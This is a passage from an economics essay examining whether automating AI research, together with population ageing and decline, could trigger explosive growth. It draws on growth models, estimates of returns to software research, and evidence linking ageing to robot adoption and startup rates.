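or simply 1/(bg) if the population is constant. The table uses σ = λ = 1 and β = 3 and has machines doing all the research, so a = 1.

| Share of goods tasks done by machines (k) | b | Initial growth of ideas | Years to explosion, constant population | Years to explosion, population falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 1% | 300 | never |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1% | 50 | 69 |
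| 0.7 | 0.33 | 10% | 30 | 36 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 10% | 5.0 | 5.1 |

The explosion date is when the formula gives an infinite growth rate, which no real economy could reach. Output growth passes 30% somewhat earlier. In the second row, that takes about 42 years with a constant population and 61 with a shrinking one.

In the first row, population decline determines whether growth takes off very late or never. With 1% growth of ideas and a 1% annual population decline, growth explodes only if machines do more than 75% of goods tasks. Even at 80%, a population decline of 2% a year or more would prevent the explosion, though no one cited in the previous sections expects the world's population to fall that fast.

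In the last two rows, the takeoff has already begun. If ideas grow 10% a year and machines do 80% of goods tasks, output is already growing by about 50% a year, and a shrinking population delays the explosion by about seven weeks. At ε = 1, population trends can determine the outcome when automation is slow or partial, but they have little effect when it is fast.

### Software research and the rest of the economy

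The illustration treats all ideas as one stock that becomes harder to add to at a single rate. But the rate differs between fields, and research has so far had much better returns in software than in the economy as a whole.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill measure these returns with r, the number of times a technology doubles when the total research effort ever put into it doubles. If AI does the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1, because each doubling then takes less time than the last, and slows when r is below 1. Bloom and colleagues' figure of 0.32 for the American economy is an r for productivity as a whole.

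For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an r of 1.4 for the efficiency of training image-recognition systems, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for problem solvers. AI research also produces systems that can do new things, which raises the estimate, and it needs computers for experiments, which lowers it. One estimate that accounts for both is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They conclude that, once AI has fully automated AI research, software progress alone has about a 50% chance of accelerating.

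They give higher odds to the hardware loops, at 65% for AI that designs better chips and 80% for robots that build chip factories. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so r for chip production is at least about 1 unless raw materials become harder to get. When loops run together, their r values add up, so they put the odds of acceleration at 75% for software and chip design combined and 90% for all three loops. They call their work a rough research note, and the odds don't account for regulation or any deliberate slowdown.

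*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a general theory. It models the economy's research sectors as a network in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more software. Like Jones's theory, it is semi-endogenous, so ideas get harder to find within each sector.

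Automating research sets off two feedback loops in the model. One is technological and runs directly from sector to sector. The other is economic, since higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In the illustration above, the corresponding condition was aλσ/(1−k) > β. In a network of sectors, one with mild diminishing returns, such as software, can also speed up growth in the others.

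The authors then run a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth reaches a singularity, in which output rises without limit in finite time, within six years. Automating as little as 5% of other work could be enough if software is already close to the threshold. If software had an r of 0.95 on its own, for instance, the other loops would need to add only slightly more than 0.05.

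A population shrinking by 1% a year loses about 6% of its people over six years, so population decline could hardly stop a takeoff that fast. But the simulation starts with software research already fully automated, and it doesn't estimate when that might happen.

### Computing power, experiments and energy

AI systems that do research run on chips, and companies cannot quickly make more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI progress could still accelerate if the numbers of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. The paper models AI research as a set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between them, so a few unautomated tasks can hold back the rest.

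In this model, AI must become both more capable, so that it can do a larger share of the tasks, and more efficient, so that each chip does more research. Neither improvement is enough alone, because efficiency gains leave the tasks that only people can do as the limit, and capability gains spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates the returns on progress in capability and in efficiency, both of which must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52), so both exceed 1, though efficiency only narrowly. In random draws from the ranges of all the inputs, progress accelerates 49% of the time. That share rises from zero in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ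 by a factor of ten, so the 49% reflects poor data as much as a real balance between the forces that speed progress up and those that slow it down.

The model also shows how much automation would offset a shrinking research workforce. At an elasticity of 0.61, halving the share of tasks that only people can do raises the ceiling on how much research a given number of people can support almost sixfold. If the research workforce shrank by 1% a year, that ceiling would fall by 1% a year, and AI could offset the fall by cutting the human-only share by just 0.4% a year, for example from 50% of tasks to 49.8%. This is why Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

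Tadepalli counts only the chips that run AI researchers. Companies also need chips to train new models and test ideas, and a shortage of those could hold up research however many AI researchers they have. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares rough estimates of this effect. The AI company Anthropic had estimated that doubling the speed of AI progress would take a productivity gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times what its staff were reporting. Redwood Research thinks researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. It puts the corresponding figure in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, at about eight.

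If progress rises with a fixed power of researchers' speed, Redwood's guess puts that power at 0.43, the AI Futures Project's at 0.33 and Anthropic's at 0.19. All three are below one half, so chips and other inputs would matter more than labour. This weakens the software loop, but a shortage of chips differs from a shortage of people because chips can be accumulated and rising output can fund more of them.

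Better methods also reduce the number of chips that a given advance requires. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. He reports that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outside estimates had typically assumed. He still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies that need less of it for each finished model can use more of it for experiments.

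Energy and materials are a slower constraint. Trammell and Korinek calculate what happens if machines can do all human work but need a resource in fixed supply, which they call land. In the long run, output grows at the rate of TFP growth divided by the fixed resource's share of income. Natural resources now earn less than 5% of income. At 5%, output would grow 20 times as fast as TFP, or 20% a year if TFP grew 1%. With human labour as the fixed input and a share of two thirds, the same formula gives only 1.5%. With land as the fixed input, growth would therefore be more than ten times faster than now, but it would not keep accelerating unless TFP growth rose, as it would if machines also did the research.

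The most serious obstacle would be a resource that machines cannot replace, which would eventually stop growth altogether. Trammell and Korinek think this is unlikely in the foreseeable future. The world uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. If energy use rose in step with output at 30% a year, it would reach the level of sunlight in about 32 years, after output had grown several thousandfold. Limits on energy could therefore eventually end explosive growth, but they need not prevent it from starting. Growth could still be held back if companies cannot build power stations fast enough, and Erdil and Besiroglu list energy, land and capital among the inputs that might not grow quickly enough.

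### How much AI research AI does in 2026

The theory depends on the share of research that AI does, which companies have only recently begun to measure. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic, estimates that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so the estimate is not independent of the system it measures.

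The share of code that AI writes is much higher, but it overstates how far automation has gone. Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code by June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and human review of that code had become the bottleneck. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. If writing code were half of a researcher's work and became instantaneous, the whole job would go only twice as fast.

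Choosing what to try next is closer to what Jones means by having ideas. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026. This is the strongest sign in the company's data that AI can do more than carry out human plans, although picking one step is easier than running a project for months.

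The evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, AP (2026) reported. By Amdahl's law, research would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast if the 26% of the work that Claude led had taken no time. The rest of the doubling would have to come from other sources, such as additional chips or AI's help with work that people led.

Outsiders cannot check the finding in detail. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of its most informative evidence at Anthropic's request, because the company feared that the evidence could help competitors. According to METR, much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. In January 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had already warned in *When AI Builds AI* that the existing evidence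 was insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research, and that nearly all of it depended on what companies chose to release.

Even complete automation at the AI companies would cover only part of the share a in the illustration, which also includes research in medicine, farming and materials, where many experiments take physical time. The share k would have to rise further. Capital still earns only about a third of income, and in the illustration growth can accelerate only once machines do more than two thirds of goods tasks. If machines did all the world's research but only a third of goods tasks, income per person would level off at 2.5 times today's, compared with 2.0 times if people did all the research. Both figures use the initial growth rate of ideas and the 1% annual population decline from the first row of the table.

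That ceiling assumes that software ideas get harder to find as quickly as other ideas do. If software's r is above 1, AI research could keep accelerating by itself, but income would accelerate too only if the gains spread to the sectors that make food, buildings and medicines. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, automating 5% of these other sectors is enough. Anthropic's index covers only its own AI research, so it does not measure how close the other sectors are to 5%.

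## The case that scarce workers speed up automation

In the extension of Jones's model, the share of goods tasks that machines do, k, is fixed. But real firms choose how much to automate, and they may automate more when workers are scarce. If so, a shrinking workforce would raise k, which would offset some of the damage from population decline and bring the conditions for a takeoff closer.

The main evidence comes from *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021), which found that the countries with the fastest-ageing populations added the most industrial robots per worker between 1993 and 2014.

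### From a shortage to a machine

Like the warehouse with its packers, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes cheaper than the worker. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, built a growth model on machines of this kind, which save labour but need more capital. If a worker earns W an hour and completes q units of a task in that time, each unit costs W/q by hand. If a machine does a unit for p, including the cost of buying, powering and repairing it, the firm automates when

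p < W/q

Suppose a welder earns $30 and makes 15 welds an hour, so each weld costs $2. A robot that welds for $2.20 is worth buying only if scarcity pushes welders' wages above $33 an hour. Another task that costs $2 a unit by hand and $3 by robot stays with people until the wage passes $45. As wages rise, firms therefore automate tasks one at a time, starting with those where robots already cost only slightly more than workers.

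The condition also explains why machines spread unevenly between countries. Where welders earn $10 an hour, a weld costs 67 cents by hand, and a shortage would have to more than triple wages before the same robot paid for itself. Zeira concluded that only countries with high productivity adopt such machines, which widens their lead. In the later *Machines as Engines of Growth*, inventors develop a machine only if wages are high enough for firms to want it. Fertility is now far below replacement in Colombia and Turkey too, but a worker shortage may bring fewer machines there than in Germany or Japan.

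Acemoglu and Restrepo add ageing to this framework. In their model, middle-aged workers (those aged 21 to 55) do production tasks, which need strength and dexterity, and older workers do support and service tasks. The division is a simplification, but in American data the ratio of blue-collar to office and service jobs does fall sharply after the age of 50 or 55. As the population ages, production workers become scarce relative to older workers, their wages rise, and more production tasks pass Zeira's test.

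Higher wages also encourage invention. A company that develops machines can earn more from them when the workers they replace are more expensive, so it has more reason to automate tasks that no machine could do before. Economists call this directed technical change, because input prices influence which inputs inventors try to save.

In the simplest version of the model, this process limits itself. As robots take over some of the scarce workers' tasks, wages rise less than they otherwise would, which gives firms in other industries less reason to automate. Wages still end up higher than before the population aged, because firms would not have automated more without that increase.

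Acemoglu and Restrepo also describe how automation could reinforce itself. If automation makes the economy much more productive, demand for workers rises, wages rise further, and more tasks become worth automating. The economy can then settle at a low or a high level of automation, and ageing raises both levels. This is the strongest theoretical reason to think that scarce workers could help start a takeoff. However, the model determines how much firms automate and has no growth over time, so it cannot show whether growth would keep accelerating.

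### Why scarcity can also discourage new technology

Economists have long suspected that scarce labour speeds up invention. H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that the United States mechanised faster than Britain in the nineteenth century because its workers were scarcer. Robert Allen later explained the Industrial Revolution in a similar way. The spinning jenny, which cut labour costs in cotton manufacturing, spread quickly in high-wage Britain but much more slowly in France and India.

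Acemoglu (2010) points out in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* that in most standard growth models, scarce labor discourages innovation. Fewer workers means fewer people to use a new technology, and high wages reduce the profits that would pay for it. Scarce labor also slows innovation in Jones's growth models, because fewer people produce fewer ideas.

Acemoglu showed that the outcome depends on how technology affects workers. Let θ be the level of technology, L the number of workers and G the output they produce together, with land and other inputs held constant. A company that develops technology at a cost C(θ) chooses θ to maximise G(L, θ) − C(θ). It stops improving the technology when the gain from a little more θ equals the extra cost. Comparing that choice at slightly different values of L gives

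dθ/dL = (∂²G/∂L∂θ) / (C″ − ∂²G/∂θ²)

The denominator is positive whenever the company has found its best choice, so the sign depends on the numerator, which measures whether better technology raises or lowers the output that one more worker adds. A smaller workforce leads to more advanced technology if technology lowers that output, as when machines replace workers, and to less advanced technology if technology raises it.

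A firm with 100 workers, each paid $50,000 a year, illustrates both cases. A tool that lets each worker produce $5,000 more a year is worth $500,000 a year to the firm. Machines that each do one person's job for $45,000 a year would save the same amount, $5,000 on each of 100 jobs. If a shortage cuts the workforce to 90 and raises the wage to $55,000, the tool is worth only $450,000, because fewer people use it. The machines then save $10,000 on each of 90 jobs, or $900,000.

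Acemoglu doubted that the second case describes modern rich countries in general. Technology has raised wages over the long run, which suggests that it mostly makes workers more productive, although machines that replace workers can eventually raise wages too. He allowed that scarcity might have spurred invention in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries but not now. His study with Restrepo, published eleven years later, found that scarcity still spurs invention, at least of factory machinery.

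### The evidence from 60 countries

Acemoglu and Restrepo measured robot adoption with data from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body that surveys robot suppliers. For each of 60 countries, they divided the growth in the number of robots between 1993 and 2014 by the number of industrial workers in 1990. Using the 1990 workforce matters because otherwise a country that lost factory jobs would appear to be automating even if it bought no robots.

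They measured ageing as the change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 or more to people aged 21 to 55. The later years are UN projections, which they included because a robot lasts about 12 years and a firm buying one has to consider the workers it will have later. The ratio rose by 0.51 in Germany and by 0.28 in the United States.

The main comparison controls for region, income per person, population, schooling and the age structure in 1990. A country that aged 20 points more than another, roughly the difference between Germany and the United States, added 0.15 more robots per thousand industrial workers each year. Over the whole period, that adds up to three extra robots per thousand workers, or half the gap in robots between Germany and the United States. The average country in the sample had only 3.5 robots per thousand workers in 2014.

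They ran similar comparisons for trade in robots and for American patents in robotics. The table shows the results for a 20-point difference in ageing.

| Outcome | Countries | Effect of 20 points more ageing | Variation between countries that ageing alone accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in robots per thousand industrial workers, 1993–2014 | 60 | 3 more robots | 35% |
| Robots as a share of imported intermediate goods, 1996–2015 | 129 | 89% higher | over 20% |
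| Robots as a share of exported intermediate goods, 1996–2015 | 103 | 2.6 times as high | about 50% |
| Robotics patents relative to other patents, 1990–2015 | 69 | 27% higher | 35% |

Acemoglu and Restrepo give the last three effects as 64%, a doubling and 24%, but they read changes in logarithms as percentages, which understates large changes. They write in their introduction that ageing accounts for close to half of the variation in the adoption of "robots and other automation technologies". For robots alone, the figure is 35%.

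Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of the effect depends on how they measure it. When they give more weight to countries with more manufacturing, ageing explains about 80% of the gap in robot adoption between Germany and the United States. An earlier version of the paper, also titled *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018), counted only people aged 26 to 55 as middle-aged and found that ageing explained 25% of the gap. Ageing increases robot adoption in both versions, but the true share of the gap it explains could plausibly be anywhere between a quarter and four fifths.

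The robot sample leaves out Japan, the country people mention most often in this debate, because the IFR stopped counting some dedicated machinery there as robots in 2000, so the figures from before and after that year are not comparable. The export data include Japan.

### Whether ageing is the cause

Countries that age quickly could have other traits that favour robots. Germany, for example, has a strong engineering industry. Robots could also cause ageing, if workers leave countries where robots are taking their jobs.

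To rule out migration as an explanation, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984, which were not influenced by expectations about robots. The estimate barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.78 extra robots a year per thousand workers for a 100-point rise in ageing. They also compared 1993–2005 with 2005–14 within each country, which removes the influence of permanent features such as an engineering tradition. The estimated effect was about as large, but much less certain. Current and expected ageing predicted robot adoption after 1993, but ageing between 1950 and 1990 did not.

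Differences between industries fit the theory well. A 10-point rise in ageing brought 0.25 more robots a year per thousand workers in the chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals industry, which depends heavily on middle-aged workers, but 0.05 more in textiles, which depends on them much less. In American data, robots reduced employment and wages mainly for people aged 35 to 54 and had no effect on those over 65. Ageing also raised wages in manufacturing relative to other work, as the mechanism requires.

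The evidence from within the United States is weaker. There are no local figures for robots, so "Demographics and Automation" uses the presence of a robot integrator, a company that installs and maintains robots, in each of 722 local labour markets. About 20% had one. In a direct comparison, a 10-point increase in ageing raised the chance of having an integrator by only 1.5 percentage points, but the effect was 6.5 points when ageing was predicted from past birth rates. The paper's preferred estimate is the larger one because people move between US regions more often than between countries, which can distort the direct comparison. The fourfold gap between the estimates leaves the size of the local effect very uncertain.

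Women are less likely than men to do blue-collar work, so the theory implies that production workers should become scarcer, and robots more common, as women make up more of the workforce. However, the authors found no consistent link between women's employment and robots. They call this potentially puzzling and suggest that women's employment may itself respond to the decline of manufacturing.

Studies of sudden labour shortages with causes other than ageing also link scarce workers to automation. Clemens and co-authors, cited by Acemoglu and Restrepo, found that when the United States excluded Mexican seasonal farm workers, known as braceros, farms responded by adopting mechanical harvesters and switching to crops that were easier to mechanise. Lewis found that metal and equipment plants automated more in American cities that received fewer low-skilled immigrants in the 1980s.

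### How much of the shortage robots fill

Even if ageing leads to more robots, robots alone probably replaced only a small part of the missing labour. In 1990 the OECD countries had on average 0.45 older people for each middle-aged one. If that ratio rises by 10 points while the number of adults stays the same, the number of middle-aged people falls by 6.5%. At the same rate, an industry with 1,000 workers would lose about 65 of them. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that a 10-point rise leads to 1.6 extra robots per thousand workers, so each robot would have to do the work of about 40 people to fill the gap. Ageing countries also bought more automatic welding machines and computer-controlled machine tools, which also helped.

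The effect on productivity is ambiguous for a related reason. In the model, when one worker in a hundred moves from the middle-aged group to the older one, output changes in proportion to

older wage − middle-aged wage + rental value of the extra machines

If a middle-aged worker earns $50,000 and an older one $46,000, replacing the first with the second lowers output unless firms add machines worth more than $4,000 a year in rent. In data on 24 countries from 1995 to 2007, 10 points more ageing lowered output per worker by an estimated 1.9%, with a standard error of 3.8%, so the true effect could be a gain or a loss. Within ageing countries, however, output per worker grew faster in industries with many tasks that robots can do. It grew about 16% more over the period in an industry near the top of that ranking than in one near the bottom. Workers' share of income also fell in ageing countries,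 especially in the industries with the most scope for automation.

Scarcity in this research also means fewer middle-aged people relative to older people, rather than a shrinking population overall. In separate estimates, a fall in the number of middle-aged people raised robot adoption, and a fall in the number of older people reduced it by about as much, so the two effects roughly cancel out if both groups shrink at the same rate. Population growth had no relationship with robot adoption once the estimates accounted for ageing. This contradicts earlier work by Abeliansky and Prettner, which linked automation to slower population growth.

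In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, firms can rent machines at a fixed price, so halving both groups of workers leaves wages unchanged. Acemoglu and Restrepo also assume that the cost of developing a machine is proportional to the size of the industry that will use it. If that cost were fixed, as Hanson assumes for complex systems, firms in a smaller economy would have less reason to develop new machines.

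The boost that ageing gives to robot adoption is likely to fade, because when a population shrinks at a constant rate for long enough, its age structure stops changing. If everyone lived to 85, a population of constant size would have 0.83 people over 56 for each person aged 21 to 55, and one that shrank by 1% a year would have 1.14. Robot adoption would get a boost while the ratio rose from 0.83 to 1.14, but not afterwards, even though the population went on shrinking.

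### Robots since 2014

In 2024, the countries with the most robots per worker were still mostly ageing ones. South Korea had 1,220 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, according to IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*. Germany had 449, Japan 446 and the United States 307, as Wiley Industry News (2026) reported from the same data. These densities are not directly comparable with Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures for 2014, which also count construction, mining and utility workers, so the ratios between countries are a fairer comparison.

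| | Robots per worker relative to the United States, 2014 | Robots per worker relative to the United States, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Germany | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Japan | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| United States | 1.0 | 1.0 |

South Korea, which was ageing fastest in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sample, has moved much further ahead. Germany was also ageing much faster than the United States, yet its lead has shrunk, which ageing alone would not explain. Four countries are too few to test the link, and differences in industry also affect robot use. South Korea, for example, has large electronics and car industries, which use many robots.

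South Korea still has the highest robot density, nearly three times that of fifth-placed Sweden, according to figures published in November 2026 (Evertiq, *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige*, 2026).

China shows how much these rankings depend on counting workers correctly. The IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) ranked it third in the world, close to Germany and Japan. After China's statistics office updated its labour market figures, the country's density was 166 and its rank 22nd, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas*. The drop came from the revised worker count, and China still has about 2 million robots, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan.

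Year-to-year changes in robot installations have other causes besides ageing. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 20% more than a year earlier and 59% of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The president of the International Federation of Robotics credited a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago, though the federation also expects labour shortages to keep demand growing. Installations fell by 11% in the European Union, which is also ageing, according to Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026).

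The number of robots in the world's factories grew by 9% in 2025, to 5 million, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that pace the number doubles every eight years, whereas an economy in explosive growth would double in less than three.

### Offices and services

AI can do many tasks that industrial robots cannot, including the office work that employs far more people than factories do in rich countries. But Acemoglu and Restrepo found an effect of ageing only on industrial automation. Ageing countries did not import relatively more computers or produce relatively more computing patents. They also did not import more laundry or vending machines, which suggests that firms were automating to replace production workers, not to serve older customers. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that there was little research on automating work outside production.

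Their model even gives a reason to expect ageing to slow automation in offices. Older workers, who do the support and service tasks, become more plentiful relative to middle-aged ones. Their wages fall, so firms gain less by automating those tasks. An older workforce may also be slower to start using AI. But a shortage in one occupation can raise wages there whatever happens to the average age, and Zeira's condition applies to bookkeepers and nurses as much as to welders.

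Acemoglu's result also applies to office AI, because the same system can help an employee or do the employee's job. A staff shortage makes it more attractive to use AI to replace employees, but reduces the total value of using it to help them. Whether scarce workers encourage companies to develop AI for offices or discourage them will therefore depend on which use dominates.

Even where AI replaces people, scarcity may make little difference to when jobs are automated. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an AI worker would cost about $15,000 a year. An AI worker at that price would easily pass Zeira's test for a job that pays $60,000, and a 10% rise in the wage would change nothing. Automation would then depend on whether AI can do the job at all. If an AI worker cost $150,000 a year, the wage would have to rise to two and a half times its current level before AI was worth using.

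A shortage of workers speeds up automation most when a machine costs about as much as the workers it would replace and is getting cheaper slowly. A 10% rise in wages favours the machine as much as a 9% fall in its cost. If the cost of an AI system halved every year, it would fall by 9% in about seven weeks, so a shortage that raised office wages by 10% would bring automation forward by less than two months. If a robot's cost fell by 2% a year, the same rise in wages would bring automation forward by almost five years. Ageing is therefore more likely to speed up automation in physical work, where robots are still expensive, than in the office work that AI has reached first.

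## The case that ageing weakens demand, business creation and the uptake of AI

A shortage of workers gives firms a reason to automate, but the missing workers would also have bought things, and some would have started companies or shown older colleagues how to use new software. If ageing weakens these activities, it could slow the spread of AI even while it makes workers scarce.

### Smaller markets

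In 2026 Noah Smith replied to a paper by Acemoglu, Autor and co-authors that linked low birth rates to faster growth in output per working-age adult. He argued that people "aren't just labor supply; they also create labor demand". A firm buys a robot or an AI system because it expects to sell what the machine produces, and a smaller population buys less. Smith compares babies with immigrants, who usually have little effect on wages, probably because they buy goods as well as make them. By the same logic, a smaller generation would leave wages roughly unchanged and give firms no new reason to automate.

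The comparison fits a shrinking population better than an ageing one. An immigrant adds both a worker and a buyer, whereas low fertility reduces the number of workers while the large older generations keep buying. The euro-area projection that Weil cites implies 157 adult buyers for every 100 people of working age in 2050, up from 135 in 2019. Ageing therefore makes workers scarcer relative to buyers for several decades. Smith's argument becomes stronger once the large generations have died and the market shrinks along with the workforce.

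A smaller market could also discourage invention, because a new product costs the same to develop however many people buy it. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, tested this with medicines. In their model, the company with the best drug in a category earns a profit m on each dollar of its sales S until a rival invents a better one. If better drugs arrive at a rate of v a year and the interest rate is i, owning the best drug is worth mS/(i + v). Companies expand their research until the last dollar they spend on it brings in exactly a dollar. If each dollar yields d new drugs, that means d × mS/(i + v) = 1, or

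v = d × m × S − i

When the interest rate is low, a market that is 1% larger therefore attracts about 1% more new drugs.

A good drug increases sales in its own market, so comparing sales with inventions would not test the model. Acemoglu and Linn instead used changes in the age of the American population to estimate market size. They divided drugs into 33 categories and used household surveys to find the share of income that each age group spent on each category. They kept those shares fixed and let only the incomes and sizes of the age groups change between 1970 and 2000. As the baby boomers grew older, the potential market shrank for drugs that young people use and grew for drugs that middle-aged people use.

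A drug category whose potential market grew by 1% gained about 3.8% more new non-generic drugs and 3.5% more drugs with entirely new active ingredients. These effects are much larger than the model's 1%, but people's actual use of drugs in a category also rose by about 4% for each 1% of growth in its potential market, so the number of new drugs rose roughly in proportion to actual use.

That figure overstates the effect of population decline because it comes from comparing drug categories with one another. It measures where companies direct their research, which can change a great deal while the total stays the same. When Acemoglu and Linn dropped the controls for changes common to all categories, a 1% larger market brought only 0.22% more non-generic drugs and 0.41% more new active ingredients. At those rates, a total market 10% smaller would yield about 2% fewer non-generic drugs and 4%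 fewer new active ingredients. Other trends over the period may distort these estimates, but later work also points to a weak response. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* finds that a 1% larger market brings well under 0.5% more new drugs, with about $1.8 billion of extra revenue needed for each additional one.

Science may respond even less to market size than product development does. *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins) studied Medicare Part D, which expanded drug insurance for older Americans and so enlarged the market for their medicines. It found no effect on biomedical research in the following decade.

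Rising incomes can also make up for a fall in the number of buyers. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, the size of a market depends on the total income of its buyers. If the population falls by 1% a year and income per person rises by 2%, the market still grows by 1% a year. It shrinks only if income per person grows more slowly than the population falls, as in Jones's forecast. With a β of 3, his model predicts that after 50 years the population will be 61% of today's and income per person 1.3 times today's, making the total market 21% smaller. In that case, a shortage of ideas would start the slowdown and weak demand would make it worse.

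Firms in a shrinking country can also sell abroad. Acemoglu and Linn's result held up when they counted West European and Japanese buyers along with Americans, which suggests that drug companies respond to demand across the rich world. The evidence is weak, though, because the age structures of these populations changed in similar ways. Exports also cannot help once the world's population starts falling, which the projections put anywhere between 2056 and 2084.

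AI companies already have a world market. ChatGPT had 500 million users worldwide by early 2024, more than the population of the United States, according to research cited in *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026). At this stage, new users also affect demand far more than population trends do. Henseke reports that the share of American workers using generative AI on the job rose from 26% in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026. That is an increase of about two thirds, while a workforce shrinking by 1% a year would have lost little more than 1% over the same period.

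Spreading the development cost over fewer people would make little difference either. Suppose an AI system costs $5 billion to develop, lasts two years and has a billion customers. Covering the cost would take $2.50 a year from each customer, or $2.78 with 10% fewer customers. Losing buyers would matter more for specialised products with few customers, such as a robot built for one country's hospitals.

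### Fewer new firms

In 1979, 13% of American firms with employees were new. By 2007, the share had fallen to about 10%. Karahan, Pugsley and Şahin (2019), in *Demographic Origins of the Startup Deficit*, attribute much of the fall to slower growth of the workforce. In their model, existing firms can expand only so far before extra workers add less and less. When more people look for work, new firms appear to hire them, and the number of firms grows in step with the number of workers. If a share x of firms closes each year and the workforce grows at a rate n, then

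startup rate = (n + x) / (1 + n)

If 9% of firms close each year, the startup rate is 10.8% when the workforce grows by 2% a year and 9.9% when it grows by 1%. It is still 8.1% when the workforce shrinks by 1%, because new firms are needed to replace those that close.

The full effect is larger, because young firms are the most likely to close. When fewer firms start, there are fewer young firms, so fewer close and need replacing. With this effect included, one percentage point less workforce growth eventually lowers the startup rate by 1.3 points in the model. Karahan and colleagues tested the prediction across American states. A local boom could attract both workers and new firms, so they predicted each state's workforce growth from its birth rate 20 years earlier and, separately, from long-standing migration patterns. One point less growth lowered the startup rate by 1.19 points, close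 to the model's figure.

*From Population Growth to Firm Demographics* (Hopenhayn, Neira and Singhania, 2022) also considers the effect of the baby boom. The baby boomers' entry into the workforce led to a wave of new firms, and the startup rate was still rising in 1978. As those firms grew older and larger, they left less room for new ones. The share of American firms more than ten years old rose from 32% in 1986 to 48% in 2014. *Population Growth and Firm Dynamics* (Peters and Walsh, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which new firms introduce new products or improve existing firms' products.

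| Study | Fall in the startup rate | Share due to slower workforce growth |
|---|---|---|
| Karahan and colleagues, working paper | 13% to 10%, 1979–2007 | About 60% |
| Karahan and colleagues, journal version (2024) | The same long-run decline | About half |
| Hopenhayn and colleagues | 6 points, 1978–2014 | Most of it |
| Peters and Walsh | Since 1980 | Nearly all |

These shares overstate the role of births. The growth of the workforce also slowed because women's employment stopped rising, and in Karahan and colleagues' working paper the working-age population alone explains only about a third of the fall in the startup rate. Hopenhayn and colleagues attribute 55% of the decline they study to the passing of the baby boom, which will not happen again. They estimate that the lasting effect on the startup rate is about 1.5 points for each point of workforce growth. A country whose workforce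 went from growing 1% a year to shrinking 1% a year would therefore lose about three points from its startup rate, for example from 10% to 7%.

Ageing could discourage new firms in other ways. Karahan and colleagues cite research that finds incentives to start a business are weaker when the workforce is older, and a model in which older consumers are less likely to want new products.

Slower workforce growth reduces productivity gradually. In Inokuma and Sánchez (2023), *From Population Growth to TFP Growth*, an economy with more old firms grows more slowly if those firms improve more slowly than average. They estimate that the slowdown in US workforce growth between 1970 and 2060 will eventually lower annual productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points. For Japan, where the workforce is already shrinking, they estimate a loss of 0.6 points, measured from 1950. Fifty years of growth 0.3 points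 lower would leave productivity 14% below where it would otherwise be. This would be a serious loss for an economy growing at 2% a year, but an economy growing at 30% would make it up in about seven months.

Peters and Walsh find that growth rises for about two decades before it falls. With fewer new rivals, each product keeps its market for longer and is worth more to its owner. That attracts firms with additional products, and the greater variety makes people richer. This one-time gain is followed by a lasting fall in growth. In the journal version, Peters and Walsh (2026) conclude that lower population growth also increases the market power of existing firms, though in the working paper they put the rise in these firms' mark-ups at only about 1%.

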